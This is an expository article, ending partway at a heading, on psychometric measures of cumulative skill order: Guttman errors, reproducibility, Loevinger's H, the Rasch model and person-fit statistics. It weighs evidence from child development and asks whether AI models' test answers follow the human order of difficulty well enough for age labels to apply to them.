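Real answers almost never fit the triangle exactly, so researchers count the departures from it. One way is to count Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the test taker failed the easier one and passed the harder one. The child in the first section, with the pattern 11110100, makes one such error, by failing item 5 and passing item 6. The model, with the pattern 00101111, makes 14. It failed items 1 and 2, which are both easier than all five items it passed, and item 4, which is easier than four of them.

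Five passes and three failures can produce at most 15 errors, of which the child made 1 and the model made 14. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* calls this fraction the U1 statistic, which is 0.07 for the child and 0.93 for the model. A related statistic, U3, gives more weight to errors on very easy and very hard items because such errors are less likely to happen by accident. The child's pattern would have been perfectly orderly if the child had failed item 6 instead of item 5, and the model's would have been perfectly reversed if it had failed item 3 instead of item 4.

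Guttman's own measure, the coefficient of reproducibility, counts single answers instead of pairs:

reproducibility = 1 − (answers that differ from the predicted pattern) / (all answers)

To calculate reproducibility, a researcher has to decide which pattern to predict. One convention bases the prediction on the raw score. Both test takers passed five items, so the predicted pattern for each is 11111000. The child departs from it on two items and the model on six, so reproducibility is 0.75 for the child's row of answers and 0.25 for the model's. Kenny and Rubin (1977) redefined reproducibility along these lines in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*. According to Linacre (1992), in *Stochastic Guttman Order*, the statistics programs SAS and SPSS-X use the same convention by default.

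Guttman drew the line between passes and failures wherever it left the fewest errors for each person. This gives the child one error and a reproducibility of 0.875, but the line could go after either item 4 or item 6. Linacre shows the same ambiguity with the pattern 1010. For the model, the best line comes after item 8, which leaves three errors and a reproducibility of 0.625. This places the model at the top of the scale, as if it could do every task and its three failures, including the one on counting nine buttons, were slips.

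Researchers usually compute the coefficient for a whole group and, following Guttman, require at least 0.90. Under the raw-score convention, a group of 100 children would just reach 0.90 on the eight-item test if 60 had perfect patterns and 40 each had one swap like the child's.

### Why 0.90 can be easy to reach

Very easy and very hard items inflate the coefficient, which is its main flaw. Nearly everyone passes the easy items and fails the hard ones, so predictions about them are nearly always right, whatever the person's other answers. For the eight-year-olds in the first section, someone who knew only the failure rates and always guessed the more common result would predict 80% of the answers correctly. A test with four items that 98% of people pass and four that 98% fail would have a reproducibility of about 0.97 even if the items were unrelated to each other.

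CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis* shows a common correction, using ten people's answers to five questions. The reproducibility is 0.90, but guessing the more common answer to each question would be right 60% of the time. The scale therefore improves on guessing by 0.30 out of a possible 0.40, which gives a coefficient of scalability of 0.75. On the eight-item test, where guessing would be right 80% of the time, the same reproducibility would give a scalability of only about 0.5, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.60.

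This correction has several versions. Herbert Menzel proposed in 1953 comparing the errors with the largest number possible, while others compare them with the number expected by chance. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, simulated answers and found that the two versions gave very different values for the same data, although researchers use a threshold of about 0.60 for both. He also found that reproducibility hardly depended on the number of items or people but did depend on how widely the items and people were spread. A reproducibility of 0.90 implied a sample of people with very different abilities.

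Developmental psychologists often require a scale to meet two thresholds. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills*, a study of infants and of children with autism, used a method that requires a reproducibility of at least 0.90 and an index of consistency, which corrects for chance, of at least 0.50. A group of AI models that reached a reproducibility of 0.90 on a test full of very easy items would meet only the weaker requirement.

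### Loevinger's H and Mokken scaling

The psychologist Jane Loevinger built the comparison with chance into the measure itself in the late 1940s. Her coefficient, H, starts from pairs of items:

H = 1 − (Guttman errors observed) / (Guttman errors expected if the items were unrelated)

In van Schuur's example, 60 of 100 people pass an easy item and 20 pass a harder one. If the items were unrelated, 40% of the 20 who passed the harder item would have failed the easier one, which makes 8 expected errors. Only 2 did, so H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect Guttman scale has an H of 1, and unrelated items have an H of about 0. For a whole test, the researcher adds up the observed errors and the expected errors over all pairs before dividing. Pairs of extreme items then add little to either sum and can no longer make a test look cumulative.

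H describes a group of people, but the same idea works for one test taker. If the child's five passes fell on the eight items at random, the expected number of Guttman errors would be half of 15, or 7.5. Dividing the observed errors by this number and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 1/7.5 = 0.87 for the child and 1 − 14/7.5 = −0.87 for the model. A negative value means the answers fit the order worse than random answers would.

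In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken turned H into a method for building scales. His rule of thumb is to accept a set of items if every pair has a positive H and each item has an H above 0.30 with the rest. A whole scale is usually called weak if its H is at least 0.3, medium from 0.4 and strong from 0.5. These thresholds are low compared with Guttman's ideal, since a scale with an H of 0.3 has 70% as many errors as unrelated items would. Mokken accepted that passing a harder item makes passing an easier one more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

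He also required that people who do better on the rest of the test be at least as likely to pass any given item. Van Schuur checks this using 1,019 Dutch people's answers to nine questions about religious belief. Among those who said no to the other eight questions, 7% believed in reincarnation. The share rose steadily to 98% among those who said yes to seven of the others, but fell to 93% among those who said yes to all eight. Van Schuur calculates that this drop is too large to be due to chance, so a researcher might remove the reincarnation question.

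Researchers sometimes remove people as well. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, which examined a well-known test of reasoning with visual patterns, left out 14 people who had each made more than 15 Guttman errors before calculating H. This step is recommended because such answers may come from people who weren't trying. But it means a published H can describe only the people whose answers were already fairly orderly. Screening AI models in the same way might discard the results that matter most for an age label.

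### The Rasch model and what a raw score can carry

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch replaced Guttman's strict rule with a probability. In his model, each person has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

P(pass) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 95% if it is three units higher. Van Schuur notes that multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by a larger constant makes the chance rise more abruptly from 0 to 1, and that in the limit this produces a Guttman scale.

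The Rasch model gives a precise reason for reporting only the total. Suppose a person passes r items, and call the sum of those items' difficulties B. If the answers are independent of each other once ability is fixed, the probability of the whole pattern is

P(pattern) = exp(rθ − B) / C

where C is the product of the terms 1 + exp(θ − b) for all the items on the test and is the same for every pattern. For two patterns with the same raw score, both rθ and C cancel out when one divides one probability by the other. What remains depends only on the items' difficulties. So once we know how many items a person passed, knowing which ones tells us nothing more about ability. Statisticians say that the raw score is sufficient for ability.

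If the eight items have difficulties from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of one, the difficulties of the items the child passed add up to −6.5, and those of the items the model passed add up to 6.5. Under the Rasch model, the child's pattern is therefore exp(13), or about 440,000, times likelier than the model's at any ability level. The exponent 13 is also the difference between their numbers of Guttman errors, because with items one unit apart each extra error divides a pattern's probability by e, or about 2.7. Among test takers who pass five items, 52% would have the perfect pattern, 19% would have the child's, and about one in 2.3 million would have the model's.

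The formula still gives both test takers the same estimated ability, 1.04, because it uses only their raw scores. Someone with that ability has a 99% chance of passing item 1 and an 8% chance of passing item 8. The child passed item 1 and failed item 8, as expected, while the AI model did the opposite. The raw score is sufficient only if the Rasch model fits the test taker, which can't be determined from the raw score itself. Linacre argues that sorting people by raw score leads directly to the Rasch model as the only explanation of the data. By that argument, a table that converts raw scores into ages or grades relies on the Rasch model even if the publisher has never used it.

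*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the same objection to giving language models personality questionnaires. Such a test is a mathematical model fitted to data from a specific human population. A language model's answers may fit a different mathematical model, with fewer traits or one in which a trait such as open-mindedness has no meaning.

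### Person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics measure how far one test taker's answers depart from what the scale predicts. Psychologists had practical reasons to look for such departures long before anyone tested language models. A pupil who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have copied the answers to the hard ones. Someone who fills in a survey without reading it also leaves a pattern of answers that doesn't match their score.

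One of the most popular is l_z, which starts from the logarithm of the probability of the test taker's answers, l, and compares it with the value one would expect from someone of the same ability:

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

A value near zero means the answers are about as probable as usual, and a large negative value means they are much less probable. With the difficulties above, the child's l_z is about +0.3 and the model's is about −8.4. On a long test, values below −2 should occur only about 2% of the time if the Rasch model holds.

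The −8.4 shouldn't be taken literally, however, because there are only eight items. Under a bell curve, the chance of a value that low would be less than one in ten quadrillion. The exact chance that someone with five passes has a pattern at least as disorderly as the model's is about one in 1.7 million, which is billions of times higher but still very small.

The examiner also doesn't know a test taker's true ability and has to estimate it from the same answers. This makes l_z vary less than a standard bell curve, so testers who ignore the effect flag too few people. The usual correction can flag too many. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, simulated 12-item tests taken by people whose answers fitted the model. At a threshold that should have flagged 1% of them, the usual corrected version flagged 1.7% and a simpler version flagged 1.2%.

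Even a reliable flag doesn't show what caused the misfit. Sinharay notes that l_z tests for misfit of any kind, and that a statistic designed for one suspected cause may be better at detecting it. Investigators of exam fraud should also look at other evidence, such as seating charts, video recordings and interviews. For AI models, the answer format is another possible cause. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found a model that got all 122 logic puzzles right when the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". A person-fit statistic might flag that model, but its skill at logic wouldn't explain the misfit.

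Answers can also be too orderly. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had a language model answer 14 questionnaire items in the role of many different people, and compared the results with Rasch scales built from human answers. It used infit, a statistic related to l_z that is close to 1 when answers vary as much as the Rasch model predicts. Infit for the human answers was between 0.80 and 1.27. For 12 of the items, the language model's values were between 0.45 and 0.68, so it answered them more predictably than people do. The other two items, both about malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78, because the language model treated them as much harder than people had. Averaging over all 14 items would have hidden this misfit.

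### Order among models and order among people

All of these measures need an order of difficulty, and the result depends on whose order it is. Researchers can rank items by how many AI models fail them or by how many people fail them. Suppose three models take the eight-item test, with the items still in the order of difficulty for eight-year-olds:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Raw score | Guttman errors in the human order |
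|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 of 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 of 15 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 of 7 |

These models form a perfect Guttman scale among themselves. Each stronger model passes every item that a weaker one passes, so anyone who knows the items' order of difficulty for the models can tell from a raw score exactly which items a model passed. But measured against the human order of difficulty, the models' responses contain the maximum possible number of errors.

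If every model followed the human order, the models would also form an orderly scale among themselves. But models can form an orderly scale without following the human order, as the three models show. An age or grade label describes what a person with that score can usually do, so it fits a model only if the model follows the human order. A study that takes its item difficulties from the models' own answers can't test whether they follow that order, however many models it includes.

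Much of the research on AI benchmarks is of that kind. For example, *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) could usually rank models almost correctly from a fraction of a benchmark's questions. With 725 of the 5,761 questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from all the questions. This makes testing cheaper, but a well-chosen sample can reproduce the models' total scores whether or not the stronger models pass every question that the weaker ones pass.

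Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,348 models to the same 5,761 questions, with difficulties estimated from those answers. They highlight two models whose total numbers of correct answers differed by only 14. On a perfect Guttman scale, there would have been only 14 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There were actually 2,158, compared with about 2,830 expected if their answers had been unrelated. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how orderly the whole group is, but it does show that even models with nearly equal totals can differ on many questions.

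An age label needs the items to have the same order of difficulty for everyone, apart from ties, and they do under the condition Mokken called double monotonicity. A high H doesn't establish this. Two items can both become easier as ability rises, but one so much faster that it is the harder of the two for weak test takers and the easier for strong ones. Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2010), in *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, therefore treat a shared order, which they call invariant item ordering, as an important property in its own right. Van Schuur describes a simple check, comparing the order of the pass rates in different groups, such as men and women or people of different ages. For an age label on an AI system, the groups to compare are people and models.

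*The development of early social cognitive skills in neurogenetic syndromes* tested whether children with three genetic syndromes passed a series of social tasks in the same order as typical infants and autistic children. It grouped tasks that children master at about the same age into one step, so passing those tasks in a different order didn't count as an error. The method needs no comparison group matched for age or ability, because the order itself is the standard. Researchers could test an AI model against a children's order in the same way.

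A few studies have directly compared how difficult items are for people and for models. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) gave college algebra questions repeatedly to several language models and ranked the questions by difficulty. The ranking from GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, about as high as a ranking based on 50 people. GPT-4, the stronger model, followed the human order less closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Both of these early models followed the human order fairly well, but only within algebra, which covers a short stretch of human development. An age label assumes that the order also holds for skills people learned many years before algebra.

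## Why the order roughly holds for children

Nearly every child who can add two fractions can also count out nine buttons. This order roughly holds because some skills are parts of others, children mature on a similar schedule, schools teach in a similar sequence, and children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Test makers have also removed many items that did not fit the order. The order has to hold only where one skill is part of another, and then only for people who use the easier skill to do the harder task.

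### Causes of the order

To add 1/2 and 1/3, a pupil multiplies to find a common denominator and then adds, and most pupils learned to add by counting. According to *Course of cognitive growth* (Bruner, 1964), higher skills in general combine simpler operations, and a child matures by learning to carry them out as one sequence. A person who works this way cannot pass the harder task and fail the easier one, except by a careless mistake. But a pupil who types the fractions into a calculator can get the same answer without these steps, so the order depends on the method used.

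Much of the evidence comes from research on the theory of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who used the word "conservation" for the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. Weisz and Zigler (1979), in *Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons*, describe an experiment by McManis with 60 young people with intellectual disabilities. One question was whether a reshaped piece of clay was still the same amount as before. A harder question was whether it was the same amount as a second, untouched piece, which requires the same understanding plus a comparison. Nobody passed only the harder question, while 13% to 18%, depending on the material, passed only the easier one.

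Researchers often guess wrong about which skills are components of others. Valliere (1978), in *The Analysis of the Operations Underlying Conservation of Number*, gave 75 children eight tasks that earlier researchers had thought necessary for conservation of number, the understanding that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change how many there are. The order of the tasks correlated with the predicted order, but the tasks were poor predictors of whether a child could conserve number. Valliere also recounts that Piaget thought children must understand cardinal number, or how many things a set contains, before they are competent with numbers, but Charles Brainerd found in the 1970s that competence in adding and subtracting came first.

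Maturation is another cause, since memory span, attention and hand control improve at similar ages in most children. Fischer and Bullock (1984) found in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* that theorists largely agreed on four periods of rapid reorganisation in thinking, which begin at about 4, 6 to 7, 10 to 12 and 14 to 16 in middle-class Western children. Maturation can fix the order of skills within one ability, since a child who can keep six digits in mind can also keep three, but it makes the order across different abilities only typical. For example, hand control and vocabulary grow in the same years, but a child with a paralysed hand can still learn words.

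The order also depends on when schools teach each skill, so it is usual but not fixed. American pupils learn to read a clock in first grade and meet negative numbers in sixth, but a parent teaching a child at home could reverse the two. Fischer and Bullock suggest that children's development may become more uneven during the school years, as they start to specialise based on their abilities and experience.

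Abilities also correlate across people. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across most mental tests. Correlation alone can make a test look cumulative. Suppose 25% of children pass a hard vocabulary item and 75% pass an easy arithmetic item. If the two abilities were unrelated, 25% of the children who passed the vocabulary item would fail the arithmetic item. If the abilities follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and a child passes each item whenever the ability it tests is high enough, only about 7% would fail it. Loevinger's H for this pair is about 0.71, although neither skill is part of the other.

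Skills correlate more strongly in a norm group that spans several years, because older children are better at nearly everything. Among children aged three to twelve, for example, nearly all who can name the months can also tie their shoelaces, even though the first skill doesn't depend on the second.

Finally, the order partly reflects the choice of items. Binet and Terman dropped items that did not become easier with age, so their finished scales contained little evidence against the cumulative assumption. Later researchers made similar choices. Weisz and Zigler describe a study by Rogers of 40 children with profound intellectual disabilities, in which the individual tasks about objects in space did not all form an orderly scale. The stages did form one when Rogers credited children with a stage for passing at least one of its tasks. Wording and format also affect how hard an item is. In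 *Constructing a Transitive Reasoning Test for 6- to 13-Year-Old Children*, Bouwmeester and Sijtsma (2006) gave 615 pupils 16 tasks that required inferences such as "A is longer than B and B is longer than C, so A is longer than C." A task's difficulty depended partly on its format and on how the researchers presented it.

### Prerequisites without a single line

In 1985 the mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne published a theory that can represent the necessary part of the order without the rest. Their knowledge space theory replaces the single line with a partial order, in which some items are prerequisites of others and many pairs have no order at all. A small example has six items:

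| Item | Task | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| a | Count out nine buttons | none |
| b | 6 + 7 | a |
| c | 48 + 36 | a, b |
| d | 4 × 6 | a, b |
| e | 48 × 6 | a, b, c, d |
| f | Name a triangle | none |

A pupil's knowledge state is the set of items the pupil can do. Write q ≼ r if everyone who can do r can also do q. A set K is then a possible knowledge state only if

r in K and q ≼ r together imply q in K

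So {a, b, d} is possible, but {a, d} isn't, because 4 × 6 requires 6 + 7. Of the 64 sets of items, 14 are possible. A Guttman scale would allow only seven, one for each raw score.

A raw score of 3 can mean that the pupil passed {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} or {a, b, f}. The total no longer determines which three, but it still rules out 17 of the 20 ways to pass three items out of six. A teacher who sees a pupil work out 48 × 6 can assume that the pupil can do items a to d, but learns nothing about whether the pupil can name a triangle.

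The general theory also allows an item to have alternative prerequisites when pupils can reach it by more than one method. Because pupils make slips and lucky guesses, ALEKS, teaching software that uses the theory, assigns probabilities to different states of a pupil's knowledge.

An age scale relies on many relations between skills besides prerequisites. For example, it would place naming a triangle below calculating 48 × 6 because most children learn to name triangles first, although neither skill requires the other. If someone learned skills in an unusual order, only the prerequisites still support conclusions about untested items.

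### How well children fit a single order

Since the 1950s, psychologists have used scalogram analysis, which looks for a Guttman scale in a set of answers, on developmental tasks. Weisz and Zigler reviewed 31 studies of Piaget's tasks to see whether people with intellectual disabilities develop in the same order as other people. They concluded that nearly all the evidence supported a similar order at a slower rate, with a possible exception for people with pronounced brain-wave abnormalities. The table gives results from four of the studies, by Woodward, Mannix, DeVries and Lister.

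| Study | People | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward (1959) | 65 people aged 7 to 16 with profound intellectual disabilities | Skills that typically develop in infancy | 59 passed every task below their highest stage |
| Mannix (1960) | 48 people with mental ages of 5 to 9 | Eight number tasks | Reproducibility 0.94 |
| DeVries (1970) | 64 children with high IQs | Ten features of how they played a game of hiding a penny in one hand | Reproducibility 0.95, index of consistency 0.66 |
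| Lister (1972) | 115 pupils aged 8 to 16 with IQs of 47 to 81 | Conservation of six properties, such as length and weight | 109 fitted one order |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the order holds. Woodward's 59 out of 65 excludes a task that had fallen in the wrong place in the order. Lister derived the order from the answers of the same pupils used to test it, and it differed from some earlier findings on other children.

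Other studies of children without disabilities found a looser order. *A study of the development of the concept of quantity* tested 100 children of average intelligence, aged 5 to 12, on eleven tasks. The results formed only a quasi-scale, in which errors are too frequent for a Guttman scale but show no second pattern. Conservation of volume came after conservation of substance and of weight, as Piaget's theory predicted, but substance and weight came in no fixed order. Two kinds of comparison came in reverse order, and conservation for separate objects and for continuous material did not follow the expected order.

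Number and classification show the same mixture. According to Valliere, scalogram studies by Wohlwill in 1960 and Siegel in 1971 placed tasks that require reasoning about changes in number after tasks that require only estimating it. In 1966 Kofsky gave eleven classification tasks to 122 children aged 4 to 9. The average order of difficulty roughly matched Piaget's prediction, but individual children often mastered the tasks in a different order, so the tasks did not form a Guttman scale. *The Development of Classificatory Behaviour in Children* (Rosenberg, 1973), however, found a single sequence among children aged 5 to 11, using a series of related tasks with the same kinds of material.

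Fischer and Bullock point out that most studies of this kind could detect only how fast children moved along one fixed sequence, and that the few that looked for different sequences found them. Whether children follow the same order also depends on how broadly researchers define a step. Two children may both learn to combine two social roles in pretend play, but one may start with the mother and the other with the father. An age scale is made up of specific items, and Fischer and Bullock expect the most variation at that level of detail.

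### People whose skills are out of order

Piaget knew that children do not apply a new kind of reasoning to everything at once. A child may understand that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage leaves the amount of clay unchanged, but believe for another year or two that it changes the weight. Piaget called this horizontal décalage, French for a gap or lag. Fischer and Bullock consider such unevenness the norm in development.

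Nobody has settled whether the gaps follow a fixed order. Piaget's colleague Bärbel Inhelder interviewed 159 people aged 7 to 52 whom Swiss officials had classed as intellectually disabled. By Piaget's account, none of them understood conservation of weight without conservation of substance, or of volume without both. However, her interviews were not fully standardised. Weisz and Zigler describe a later study in which Thomas Achenbach used optical illusions to test conservation of length, area and volume, with tasks that made the same demands on language and calculation. He found no consistent difference in difficulty. Some of the order in other studies may therefore come from the demands of the questions rather than the difficulty of the concepts.

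Children can also lose a skill and regain it. In 1967 Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever showed children two unequal rows of sweets. Valliere reports that 81% of those younger than two years and eight months chose the row with more. Success was lowest just before age four and began to recover at four and a half. One replication found a similar dip, but others did not and cited the young children's limited grasp of the word "more" as the reason. In *Regressions in Mental Development* (1982), Bever argues from a range of such cases that children do not simply add one skill to another.

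Differences between subtests are normal too. In 1976 Alan Kaufman found that the 2,200 American children in the norm group of a Wechsler test scored, on average, seven scaled points higher on their best of ten subtests than on their worst. That is the distance from about the 12th percentile to the 88th. Ten subtests that correlate at 0.4 with one another would produce an average gap of about that size, so it needs no special explanation. Decades earlier, Skalet complained in *A Statistical Study of the Responses of a Group of Normal Children* that the Stanford-Binet was a "hodge-podge of tests" and that mental age and IQ described a child inadequately.

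Some groups have characteristic strengths and weaknesses. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, usually have stronger verbal than nonverbal skills, while people with Down syndrome tend to have the reverse. Many studies of autistic children have found high scores on copying patterns with blocks and low scores on questions about everyday situations. Savants are the most extreme cases. In 1985, the neurologist Oliver Sacks described twin brothers who could name the weekday of dates thousands of years away but could not reliably add or subtract. An examiner who saw only their calendar calculations would have greatly overestimated their arithmetic.

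A child's mental age also describes an adult poorly because adults have had different experiences from children. Weisz and Zigler describe a 1941 study by Abel of 74 institutionalised young women and girls aged 15 to 21, with mental ages of 6 to 11. About 82% believed that punishment inevitably follows a misdeed, and those with higher mental ages believed it as often as the others. In some studies of typical children, this belief faded as they developed. Abel attributed its persistence to staff who controlled the girls with threats of punishment.

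### Matching people by mental age

Psychologists often compare people with intellectual disabilities to younger children of the same mental age. By the formula mental age = IQ × age / 100, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 70 has a mental age of 7, so might be matched with an average seven-year-old. In *Choices, challenges, and constraints*, Russo, Kaplan-Kahn and colleagues (2021) prefer this to matching by actual age, which makes almost any skill look specially impaired. But they point out that the formula assumes raw scores rise in a straight line with age.

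They tested that assumption on the 30 subtests of three common intelligence tests. They used the published norm tables to reconstruct the average raw score at each age up to 20, then checked whether one straight line or several best described the growth. One line was enough for only one subtest, a timed task in which children cross out target pictures. On most of the others, progress slowed between the ages of about 9½ and 12. Some breaks in the line occurred because the task changed. In one subtest, for example, children start searching for two symbols instead of one at age eight, and their raw scores drop back towards zero.

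In an invented example, the average raw score on a subtest rises by four points a year from 20 at age six to 36 at age ten, and then by two points a year to 44 at age fourteen. The standard deviation at fourteen is six points. A fourteen-year-old who scores 32 is two standard deviations below average, or an IQ of 70. The formula gives a mental age of 9.8, but 32 is the average score at age nine.

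The study concerns total scores, not the order of individual items, so a test could pass this check and still hide uneven profiles. Russo and colleagues raise that problem separately. If researchers matched people with Williams syndrome and people with Down syndrome by overall IQ, then tested their nonverbal memory, the Williams group might seem to have a memory deficit when its nonverbal skills were just weaker overall. Russo and colleagues recommend matching groups on the subtest closest to the skill in question, within an age range where growth is steady.

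### Equal skills and unequal scores

In *Measuring Knowledge and Learning* (2022), the economists James Heckman and Jin Zhou used unusually detailed records of what young children could do, from a programme in Huachi county, a poor rural area of China. Home visitors saw about 700 children every week, taught them small tasks and recorded whether they could do them. The tasks belonged to ordered levels, each with several tasks that required essentially the same skill. Drawing, for instance, had seven levels, from scribbling with a crayon to drawing caterpillars.

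For each level, Heckman and Zhou grouped children who had passed about the same share of the tasks, and split each group into a younger and an older half. In one language group, the younger half had passed 51.3% of the tasks and the older half 51.4%, although the older children had joined the programme at about 14 months old and the younger ones at about 10 months. The older children scored higher in nearly every comparison on the Denver test, a standard check of early development that covers language, movement and social skills. If scores on that test depended only on the skill, the two halves would have had the same average.

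The Denver test covers many skills besides the one used for matching, and the older children had had more time to learn them. That doesn't make it a bad test, but its total reflects age as well as the skill in question, so a younger and an older child with the same total may not have mastered the same tasks. The share of tasks passed also correlated only weakly with the Denver scores (about 0.12 or lower), though errors in the weekly records may explain part of this. A statistical analysis found at least five separate dimensions in the weekly measures.

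### How orderly a real child is

Even in the orderly studies by Mannix and DeVries, 5% to 6% of answers were out of place. At that rate, an eight-item test would have about one misplaced answer for every two children. Each study covered a narrow set of tasks, and the eleven quantity tasks already produced too many errors for a Guttman scale.

The Rasch model offers a better comparison for whole patterns. On the eight-item test from the first section, with difficulties one unit apart, children who pass five items would make an average of one Guttman error out of a possible 15, and 97% would make four or fewer. If the difficulties were half a unit apart, the average would be about three errors, and one child in five would have a perfect pattern. Even then, only about one in 3,000 would make 14 or more errors, as the invented AI model did.

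An AI model that made two or three errors on such a test would therefore be about as orderly as a child. On a test that mixed vocabulary, drawing and arithmetic, more errors would be normal, because most children are noticeably better at some of these than at others.

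## Whether models that solve harder problems also solve easier ones of the same kind

AI models are most likely to meet the cumulative assumption on a test that covers a single subject, because its harder tasks often contain the easier ones.

A model can follow the human order of difficulty on average without following it item by item, and an age or grade label depends on the item-by-item order. Suppose a model passes 95 of 100 easy items and 80 of 100 hard ones. Its pass rate is lower on the hard items, so it follows the order on average. On a Guttman scale, though, a test taker with 175 passes would have passed all 100 easy items and 75 hard ones. The model failed five easy items, and each of them forms a Guttman error with each of the 80 hard items it passed, which makes 400 errors.

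### Easy questions contained in hard ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, tested directly whether a model that solves a hard question also solves an easier one of the same kind. They built ConsisEval, which has 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In each pair, the easy question requires only some of the steps or knowledge that the hard one requires. For example, an easy question says that John has two houses with three bedrooms each and asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. Most people would work out the number of bedrooms as a step in solving the hard question.

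The easy questions came from public benchmarks. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best one and corrected it. In the 298 mathematics pairs, the easy question is a grade-school word problem that takes three steps to solve.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Yang and colleagues asked each question repeatedly to estimate the model's chance of getting it right. They then calculated a consistency score, which is the chance that a model solves the easy question in a pair given that it has solved the hard one:

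consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

Both sums run over all the pairs. Suppose there are only two pairs, and a model always solves both questions in the first pair and has a 50% chance of solving each question in the second. Its consistency is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 83%. If its chances on the two easy questions were swapped, its accuracy would stay the same but its consistency would fall to 67%.

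GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency of the 19 models tested, at 92.2%, and the weakest model had 51.0%. The 92.2% is weak evidence of a Guttman scale, because GPT-4 Turbo solves most of the easy questions anyway. In mathematics, it solved 96.2% of the easy questions overall and 96.8% of those whose harder counterpart it had solved, so solving the hard question barely raised the chance of solving the easy one. The chance rose slightly more in programming, from 85.5% to 88.1%, and the most in instruction following, from 84.2% to 91.8%.

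Yang and colleagues say that humans would in theory score 100%, barring carelessness, but they didn't test any people. The closest human evidence is McManis's experiment with reshaped clay, in which nobody passed the harder question but failed the easier one. That experiment tested only one pair of concepts, while ConsisEval has hundreds of wordy problems, which leave more room for slips.

Many of GPT-4's mistakes on the easy questions also look like human slips. In one case it reached the right answer, then took an extra step because the question included unnecessary information. In others it used Thursday's dancing time instead of Tuesday's, or counted from day one instead of day zero. A tired pupil might make any of these mistakes, so the true human score is probably somewhat below 100%. The models' scores may be too high, because some of the easy questions had been public for years and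 could have been in the training data.

Researchers have also tested models on simplified versions of hard questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models tended to fail trivial versions of famous puzzles even when they could solve the originals.

### Average accuracy as difficulty rises

ConsisEval compares two questions at a time. Two other studies from 2024 measured how accuracy changes across whole tests, from the easiest questions to the hardest.

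*GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the 2024 gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. The models were released before the exam date, so the questions were very unlikely to be in their training data. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that an AI had produced them.

Lei and colleagues then fitted a Rasch curve to the models' scores and got an R² of −0.23, which means the curve predicted the scores worse than simply using their average would. Difficulty and score were only weakly correlated, and scores varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. On some test papers, the models did about as well on the last question as on the much easier first one.

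These results are hard to interpret because the difficulty ratings came from experts' annotations combined with pairwise comparisons that language models helped to judge, rather than from how many students failed each question. The human curve was theoretical too. Without student results, the study can't rule out that real students' scores would also fit the ratings badly, which would mean the problem lies in the ratings. The mismatch shrank when Lei and colleagues measured difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's o1 model needed for a question, but this replaces the human order of difficulty with a model's.

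The clearest evidence for the average order comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They asked people how likely an average person would be to fail, and used the answers to put all five kinds of task on one scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97.

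For nearly every model and task, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. The exception was the BLOOM models on addition. People could therefore predict roughly where a model would do better or worse, but almost no model was completely reliable in any range of difficulty. A model might add numbers with dozens of digits and then get 3913 + 92 wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect on easy and medium questions.

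GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. Those gains were at the wrong end of the scale for a Guttman pattern, in which a model that solves harder questions also solves easier ones. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning, so their finding describes systems up to 2023. They also measured difficulty by how hard people expected questions to be, which can differ from what people actually fail.

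### Item difficulty for models and for students

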